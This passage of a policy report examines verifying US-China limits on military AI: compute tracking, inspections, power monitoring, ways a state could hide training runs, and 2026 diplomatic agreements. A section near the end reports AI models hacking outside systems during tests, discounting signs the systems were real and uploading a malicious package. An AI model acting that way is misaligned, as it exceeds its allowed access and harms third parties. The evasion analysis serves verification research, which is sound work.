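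**Biological design.** War on the Rocks notes that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Design software is even easier to hide than a fermenter. The United States and China both have reason to fear a pandemic started by terrorists. They could therefore agree on controls that keep dangerous tools and materials from third parties, even without opening their own laboratories to each other.

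**Weapons research.** A limit on finished weapons would be much more practical than a limit on AI weapons research. An AI system that designs a lighter car body may also help design a lighter missile. Outsiders cannot see the design work, but they can often see the tests and factories that follow. The threat is uneven because the country with the best AI and industry would gain most. Few third parties could turn such research into submarines or long-range missiles.

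**Finding nuclear forces.** Radar satellites have civilian uses, but a network that could track individual trucks continuously would arouse suspicion. Other countries can count the satellites but cannot see how well software interprets their data. The United States, Russia and China all rely on hiding some of their nuclear forces, but China has fewer warheads to lose. Few other countries could build such a network. An agreement could cap the number of satellites, but better software might then make the permitted ones good enough to track the trucks.

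**Missile defence.** Ground-based interceptors have no civilian use, although armed satellites could be harder to identify. Large radars, launch sites and flight tests are difficult to hide. Only the United States is planning a shield as large as Golden Dome, so the threat is currently one-sided and Washington would probably want something in return for a limit, as it did in 1972. Third parties make a limit less likely, since North Korea's missiles give the United States a reason to keep building.

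**Automated launch.** Software that can fire nuclear missiles has no civilian use, and a mistaken launch would be a disaster for both sides. Smaller nuclear powers might also copy a system that a great power had adopted. But a foreign government cannot see whether the software in a command bunker waits for a person's approval.

A promise not to automate nuclear launches might hold even with weak verification, because a state with secure submarines would gain little by breaking it. In the RAND model, if cheating brought a gain of 1 and the shared danger meant a loss of 100, each side would have reason to keep its promise if it saw a slightly more than 1% chance that the other would do the same. A government that expected an attack on its leaders would see a much larger gain from automation, as Moscow did when it built Perimeter.

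## How could limits on AI be verified?

Rivals would be much more tempted to break a limit on the most capable AI than a promise not to automate nuclear launches, so they would need stronger evidence that the others were complying. The kind of evidence they need depends on what the agreement limits.

| Limit on | What the other side needs to know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | How many AI chips a country has and where they are | Undeclared chips |
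| Training runs | What those chips have computed | Permitted and forbidden training use the same hardware |
| Capabilities | How well the model does on tests | A developer could submit a weaker model |
| Deployment | Which model is running, and how many copies | Copies are easy to make and hide |
| Military uses | Who uses the model, and for what | The evidence is itself a military secret |

Capabilities are especially hard to measure, because AI has no equivalent of the neutron readings that nuclear inspectors can rely on.

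Most proposals therefore start with compute, because AI chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Many of them build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). The fullest treatments since then are *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), which analyses several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

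Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four checks:

1. The owners of declared chips are using them as they claim.
2. Those uses obey the rules.
3. The declared data centres are doing nothing else on a large scale.
4. There are no large undeclared data centres.

A careful cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations of each of the first three kinds but only 30% of secret data centres, the cheat will build a secret data centre and have a 70% chance of not being caught. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals and concludes that the check for secret data centres is the first to fail as data centres get smaller.

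The main methods differ in what they reveal and how soon states could use them.

| Method | What it shows | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | Large buildings, cooling and power use | Few from satellites, more from spying | In use |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it is | Customers and locations | Feasible for new chips |
| On-site inspection | Chips, wiring and signs of tampering | Layout and equipment | Needs no new technology |
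| Re-running samples of past work | What a chip computed | Data, code and the model, unless a secure computer does the checking | Research |
| Devices on chips, networks and power cables | Activity as it happens | Little from power use, much more from network traffic | Early tests |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know | Anything staff choose to reveal | Usable now |

### Satellites, intelligence and electricity records

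Satellites can detect large data centres without the host country's permission, but they can miss small ones. Researchers usually measure compute in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles a hospital's, and a facility with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

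A state could try to hide a much larger facility under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds this technically feasible for 100,000 H100s, but large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater. Maintenance would be easier in an old mine. Underground construction would also be easier to hide, though the finished site might be easier to detect than an underwater one.

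Electricity records can reveal smaller sites. With cooling, 16 H100s use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes (Parshall, 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). Utilities have found loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. The local utility cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power entering each part of its network with its customers' meter readings.

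This would work well for a government policing its own companies. It would be much less useful against a government that is cheating, because that government could order the utility to falsify its records. Parshall assumes the measurements are trustworthy.

### Tracking the chips

One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of those chips. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

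Some chips go missing through smuggling. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At $40,000 each, that would be 75,000 chips.

A registry would also have to cover Chinese factories, though China's own chips still provide much less compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Inspectors counting chips at a Chinese factory would learn how well China was overcoming American export controls, which Beijing would want to keep secret.

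A chip's response time could help prove its location. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if a trusted server receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 km away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel but not invasive. A cheat could defeat it by extracting the chip's secret key and having another machine reply in its place.

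A list of data centres might also help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the registry and look for tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready to use but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

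Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run used 5% of a company's chips and left a trace on each of them, a random sample of 45 chips would have a 90% chance of including at least one with a trace. Shavit suggests that an owner who did not want foreigners in its data centre could remove the storage drives and send the selected chips to a neutral site.

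A company could stop a forbidden run before the inspectors arrived. Inspectors therefore need a record of what each chip did while they were away.

### Checking what the chips computed

Shavit's scheme would create such a record in four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into the chip copies the part of the model in its memory. It also stores a short code called a hash, which would change if anyone altered the copy.
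2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors collect hashes from a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript behind each one.
4. A secure computer tests whether the transcript would really have produced the saved copy, for example by re-running short stretches of the training.

The copies can be infrequent. A chip that makes one every ten days on average has a 95% chance of making at least one in a month. Repeating an entire training run would cost as much as the original, and the result would probably not match exactly.

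Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations in a world with 10 million chips would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each could check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. With 20 million similar chips, about twice as many inspections would be needed, but a limit of 10²⁷ operations would require only about a hundredth as many, because a larger run leaves traces on more chips.

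A cheater could tamper with the recording software, invent a transcript, or claim that its chips were doing other work, such as weather forecasting. Detecting data and code designed to fool these checks is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues. The transcript also contains a developer's most valuable secrets, so both sides would have to trust that the secure computer revealed only whether the run was legal.

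*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic into and out of a data centre. A gateway would hash and time-stamp the traffic, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the record. The design is still an outline.

### Monitoring chips while they work

Security features built into chips could eventually give the clearest view of what the chips are doing. But China would have to trust chips designed by American companies, and a chip's owner has years in which to tamper with it. Separate devices could monitor older chips by copying the data that passes between the chips or measuring the power they use.

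*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a power-cable sensor on one Nvidia chip. The detection software was trained to recognise the declared work and flag everything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips.

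More seriously, if the operator secretly ran some training while inspectors were recording its declared work, the sensor's software could treat hidden training as normal and raise no alarm.

A meter on a whole data centre's power supply would be easier to install. Most large training runs alternate about once a second between heavy computation and communication between chips, so their power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports detecting at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulations. The best disguise the researchers found still failed at least 87% of the time over a day of monitoring. In small experiments, it also multiplied the compute needed to train an equally good model by roughly two to four.

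These results are encouraging, but no one has yet tested the method on a real data centre with many chips. Power use also cannot show whether a training run is producing a medical model or a forbidden one.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff can report violations that no sensor would detect. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 200 such people, the chance that at least one does is 87%, but with 20 it is 18%. A state could reduce the risk of being reported by choosing loyal staff, telling most of them very little, and threatening their families.

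The 1% figure may be far too high for a closed state. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a huge staff but hid its true size until 1989.

Insiders can make inspections much more effective. UN inspectors had been working in Iraq for four years when Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected in 1995. Iraq then handed over a large store of documents it had been hiding. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the methods closest to ready, but doubt that anyone can predict how well they would work.

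### Hiding a large training run

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁷ operations or more, the limit in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review. A cheat who wants to finish one in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, needs about 1.16 × 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 4 × 10¹⁴ at 40% use, so the run needs about 290,000 of them. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they draw about 400 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces.

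Newer chips need less power for the same work. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.25 times as fast as an H100, and using less precise (8-bit) numbers doubles the speed again. A cheater can also draw less power by spreading a training run over two years. Parshall does not expect longer runs to be worthwhile, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake them.

| Chips | Length of run | Number of chips | Power |
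|---|---|---|---|
| H100-speed chips, 16-bit numbers | 100 days | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| B200, 8-bit numbers | 100 days | 64,000 | 150 MW |
| H100, 8-bit numbers | 740 days | 20,000 | 32 MW |
| B200, 8-bit numbers | 740 days | 8,800 | 20 MW |

Even the smallest of these is above the 10 MW at which satellite detection works well. A cheat could hide the computers inside a larger industrial site, but only about fifty sites in the United States use enough power to disguise a 32 MW load. These refineries, steel mills and similar plants are already heavily documented.

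The cheater could instead split a training run among many small sites connected by the internet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that $31 million of hardware could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations with every site below that threshold. The estimated cost rises to $3.8 billion for 10²⁶ operations, because coordinating thousands of sites wastes most of the computation.

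The second figure is very uncertain. Parshall revised Rahman's model, assumed faster internet connections, and found that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 300 small sites rather than Rahman's 4,700. At Rahman's prices, the hardware would cost about $240 million. Dispersal is therefore a serious problem at 10²⁶ operations and could become one at 10²⁷ if the methods improve.

Random inspections could still catch a dispersed run. Parshall calculates that if 130 sites were hidden among 235,000 businesses that use enough electricity to disguise them, fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years. American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. But New START allowed each side only 18 inspections a year, and Washington seems unlikely to let Chinese inspectors visit thousands of American businesses.

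### Why a fixed threshold stops working

A limit of 10²⁷ operations is meant to prevent a certain level of capability, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same level with less compute. Parshall uses an estimate that training becomes about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, in about two years 10²⁶ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁷ today, and in about four years 10²⁵ would be enough. The 100-day run on B200 chips would then need 1.5 MW instead of 150 MW, which is too little for satellites to detect reliably.

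Finding dispersed sites would also become much harder. In Parshall's model, catching a run of 10²⁷ operations spread over sites with 16 H100s each takes about 270 random inspections a year, while catching one of 10²⁵ operations takes about 24,000. The agreement could lower its limit every year, but it would then cover more universities and ordinary companies.

The cost of running AI is falling even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of answering a difficult science question fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. These figures exclude training costs, so they matter most for limits on deployment. If the trend continues, a budget that can run 1,000 copies of a model today could run 13,000 copies of an equally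 capable model next year.

An agreement could slow this erosion by restricting research into more efficient training. Rahman assumes efficiency would then improve by 50% a year, so a tenfold gain would take nearly six years instead of two. But that research needs far less compute than a frontier training run and would be harder to monitor. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against them. They do not think it can hold back a given level of capability indefinitely.

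### What monitoring compute would miss

A military hacking unit can use an existing model instead of training its own. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) fits on a one-terabyte drive if each parameter takes up one byte. Anyone can also download models only months behind the best, and no treaty could recall every copy.

The unit's computers would be very hard to notice. If inspectors could account for 99% of the work done by 290,000 chips, the other 1% would equal the output of 2,900 chips, plenty for a small team. Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale use from their main proposals for this reason. They also doubt that whistleblowers would help much, because so few people need to be involved.

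A secret result in cryptography would leave even less evidence. Claude's research on HAWK took about 60 hours, and a state could write down a similar discovery in a few pages. Inspectors might confirm that no one had trained a forbidden model and still not learn that one side could now read the other's messages. Better software for finding submarines would be similarly easy to hide.

Limits on training could still help indirectly by delaying the next, more capable model, but they would do little to restrict what states could do with the models they already have.

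### How much warning is enough?

Inspectors have to discover a violation early enough for other states to prevent the cheat from gaining a decisive advantage. The IAEA uses similar reasoning. It aims to detect within about a month the loss of material that a state could quickly put in a bomb, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

A hidden training run may be slow enough for a rival to discover it and catch up. Suppose a state secretly trains a model on 20,000 H100s, which takes 740 days. Its rival has 145,000 H100s in monitored data centres and could complete the same run in 100 days. If the rival takes 60 days to decide how to respond, it can discover the violation as late as day 580 and still finish by day 740. Inspections with a 95% chance of finding the project over the full 740 days would have about a 90% chance of finding it by day 580.

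A secret improvement in training methods would remove most of this margin. If it made the cheat three times as efficient, the hidden run would take 247 days. The rival would have to discover it by day 87 and would have only about a 30% chance of doing so. The rival would also be in a much weaker position if the agreement had made it dismantle its chips. MIRI's draft treaty would instead have operators switch off chips whose use no one could verify, so the chips could be restarted fairly quickly.

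Governments may need more than 60 days to respond, because the first evidence will often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, followed by a closer inspection and perhaps a temporary shutdown of the suspected site. Each step makes a mistaken accusation less likely but gives a government that is cheating more time.

Early detection matters most when a state has a lot to gain from cheating. In Parshall's account, a rational state cheats only if its chance of being caught is below *gain* / (*gain* + *penalty*). To deter cheating when the gain is four times the penalty, inspectors need at least an 80% chance of catching it. But if cheating brought a decisive strategic advantage, no one could punish the state afterwards, so the threat of being discovered eventually would not deter it.

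Hacking and codebreaking may come with almost no warning. A state could use a new hacking tool or read a rival's messages within days of the discovery, long before the next inspection. To be protected, the rival would need to have already repaired its software and changed its encryption.

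## What can rivals do without a verifiable treaty?

Hacking and codebreaking leave inspectors little to find, so a treaty may be unable to cover some of the AI work that rivals fear most. Governments can still make war less likely without one. A leading state can try to show that it would not misuse its lead, any state can make itself harder to hurt, and rivals can set up ways to explain an accident before anyone retaliates. The United States and China began work on this last measure in 2026.

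### Promising not to exploit a lead

Patell and Guest describe a strategy of restraint for the United States if its rivals think it may be about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The United States would keep developing AI but persuade China and Russia that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival. The strategy is meant to protect the United States, because even a war that it won would probably do it great harm.

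A state has little reason to believe a rival's promise if the rival loses nothing by making it. Patell and Guest therefore look for costly signals, which are actions that an aggressive state would be less willing to take. One kind is "tying hands", where a state arranges to suffer some harm if it breaks its word. For example, a US president might publicly promise never to use AI against another country's sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation.

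The penalty for breaking a promise of restraint may look small by the time the promise matters. Sanctions that would cost the United States 5% of its economy today would cost only 0.5% if AI made the economy ten times larger and the dollar loss stayed the same. An aggressive government could therefore promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

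Intentions can also change. This is called the type shift problem. If each new presidential term brings a 20% chance of an aggressive government, the chance of getting at least one such government over five terms is 67%. Power might also change the leaders who hold it. No official has ever had a decisive strategic advantage, so a rival cannot judge from anyone's record how they would behave with one.

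A promise is also hard to believe when a government's other policies contradict it. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, President Reagan offered to share his planned missile shield with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the United States was unwilling to share even dairy equipment. China would respond similarly today to an American promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, because the United States will not sell it the best American chips.

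A "foreclosure guarantee" would go further by making trampling very difficult or impossible. For example, Patell and Guest discuss hardware that would prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. But China would still need to verify that the American armed forces used only this hardware, and the guarantee would last only until the United States built a replacement. Patell and Guest describe some of their potentially more effective mechanisms as especially speculative, partly because they depend on technology that does not exist yet.

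Simpler measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules developers give their models, and changing who in government may use the most powerful systems. A pledge that covered only the government might not reassure China. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

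#### How much reassurance is enough?

Restraint can help prevent war even if it leaves China with some doubt. China would expect to be dominated only if it believed that a decisive strategic advantage was possible, that the United States was on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to dominate China. Suppose China's leaders give the first a 50% chance, and each of the others a 50% chance if the ones before it are true. They would then see a 12.5% chance of being dominated. If they would risk war only when that chance was above 10%, American measures that cut the third probability to 30% would bring the total down to 7.5%, below their threshold.

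If China were already certain of the first two, the same measures would leave the danger at 30%. Restraint is therefore most useful early, while a rival still doubts that the advantage is coming.

An American promise of restraint is also easier to believe if the American lead would be short. If China expects to catch up within one presidential term, it has to worry about one government's intentions rather than those of the next five.

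Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI. He concedes that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and treats the promises as a base for other measures.

### Being able to survive what a rival builds

A state that cannot rely on its rival's promises can try to limit the damage the rival could do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes this for the United States. In nuclear strategy, a country "rides out" an attack if it absorbs the attack before retaliating. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is for the country to avoid disaster however the race to AGI turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

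Resilience makes coming second less harmful, which weakens the case for racing. In the earlier example from the RAND model, a country that raced while its rival held back raised its expected prize by 20. If resilience raised the payoff for coming second from 20 to 60, that gain would fall to 10. Half as much shared danger would then be enough for both countries to keep holding back.

Mazarr's strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium", also centres on resilience, including better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and preparations for working with damaged systems. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, and thinks the more likely danger is a series of AI-enabled attacks and accidents, few of them caused by great powers. If he is right, the United States would benefit from resilience even if China never considered a preventive attack. But if AI progress is sudden, the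 preparations might come too late, since changing a country's encryption alone takes years.

American resilience does not make China feel safer. To reduce the risk that China attacks out of desperation, the United States would also have to accept Chinese data centres that American hackers could not disable and Chinese submarines that American sensors could not find. Many American officials would see that as a policy failure.

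Without an agreement, a government can start setting up manual backups for launch orders, repairing software and stocking medicine. These measures are much less threatening than some other defences, such as missile shields, which also look like preparations for an attack.

### What hotlines and rules at sea achieved

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice, that reduce the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The superpowers used them throughout the second half of the Cold War.

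During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters to Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington and be translated. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. An American carrier launched aircraft to help the ship, and Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing.

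American and Soviet naval ships and aircraft followed each other closely, and in May 1967 Soviet warships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* on two successive days. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep their ships clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres, and not aim weapons at each other's ships in mock attacks. Officers from both sides met every year to review what had gone wrong.

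By most accounts, dangerous encounters became rarer after the agreement, even though it did not limit the number of ships or what they could carry. It worked less well when one side wanted a confrontation. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there.

The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to answer his calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart, even though a telephone link existed.

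### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

#### Lima, November 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi made the first agreement on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." China had resisted such a declaration, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The statement mentions only the final decision, like the promises Herbert Lin criticised as vague.

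#### Washington, September 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade talks in New York in September 2026. By 26 September, both governments had described the results of Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American account, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one. The table compares the two accounts and adds what each side said after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

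| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange (September) | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | People involved in military decisions, and no autonomous "major military actions" | AI "always remains under human control", with no mention of military use |

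"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American text does not limit the talks to systems far more capable than people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, however, keeps "AI". It also says the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That memorandum could matter more in a military crisis than the AI channel, particularly if officers agree to answer calls when relations are bad.

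#### Shenzhen, November 2026

The only detailed account of the understanding on military AI comes from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions."

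The first rule would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, but the second might not. Later in the interview, Bessent mentioned only major operations, so the second, narrower rule may be closer to what the leaders agreed.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only a general remark by Xi that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. China may have accepted what Bessent described, but its published account does not commit China to anything that specific. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

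#### Did the November exchange happen?

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session. When reporters asked in October when the dialogue would meet, China's foreign ministry told them to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as scheduled for that month.

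The governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. If officials also met separately, neither government seems to have announced it or published any results. Apart from the general statements about safety, the only known product of the November diplomacy on AI is the understanding that Bessent described. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

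### When an accident looks like an attack

The incident channel addresses a problem that arose in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four such cases. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that the systems were real, and kept going. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

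Other developers have had similar accidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Suppose an American model accidentally breaks into a Chinese power company during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to servers in the United States and find that the intruder is extremely skilled. Beijing would have good reason to suspect the American government, and might cut off parts of the grid, retaliate against American networks, or put forces on alert. Washington could prevent this by warning Beijing early.

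A warning is believable partly because an attacker would lose something by sending it. A state that wanted to keep its access to the Chinese grid would not tell China where to look. Suppose China at first thinks an attack and an accident are equally likely, and expects Washington to send a prompt warning after 80% of accidents but only 20% of attacks. If a warning arrives, China should lower its estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 20%. The warning would be more convincing if it included technical records that China could compare with its own.

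The same channel makes silence more suspicious, because the chance of an attack rises to 80% if no warning arrives. That could be dangerous, since Washington cannot report an accident that a company has missed or kept to itself. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A channel between governments would therefore work much better if companies had to report such incidents to their own government within hours.

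The two sides also need to agree on what counts as an incident. If the threshold is too low, routine warnings would bury serious ones, and if it is too high, it would exclude intrusions that looked minor to the sender but alarming to the victim. Before the November session, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, called for agreement on which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a country failed to report one, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. As of mid-November, it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

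Governments will probably report companies' accidents more readily than their own. If an American military AI system exceeded its orders while spying on a Chinese network, warning China would reveal the spying, even though this is the kind of accident China would find hardest to distinguish from an attack.

### Does any of this change the balance?

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the September measures do not restrain either country's AI, change the balance between them, or provide verification or enforcement. She therefore judges them as confidence-building measures, not arms control.

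A sceptic could add that both governments have given up almost nothing. The new American rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent insisted afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead. Even a promise to involve people in military decisions may require little change, since an officer who approves an AI's recommendations without time to check them still counts as involved. Leaders might also mistake better relations for greater safety and put off harder measures.

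This criticism is right about capabilities. If China feared that an American system could soon find all its submarines, a hotline would not remove the fear, and China would be unwise to rely on an American promise. But states can also stumble into a war that neither wants, and communication can help prevent that even if their weapons stay the same. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* explained why American aircraft were in the air, though it did not alter the naval balance in the Mediterranean.

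Rivals can adopt modest measures and still agree to limits. The superpowers signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972 and the ABM Treaty the next day. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the September emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relationship, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

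Whether the US-China AI channel lasts will depend on routine arrangements that neither government has announced. Washington and Moscow staffed their hotline around the clock with trained operators and tested it every hour. The AI channel will need people who can understand a technical warning at any hour, reach a senior official, and keep answering during a crisis over Taiwan.
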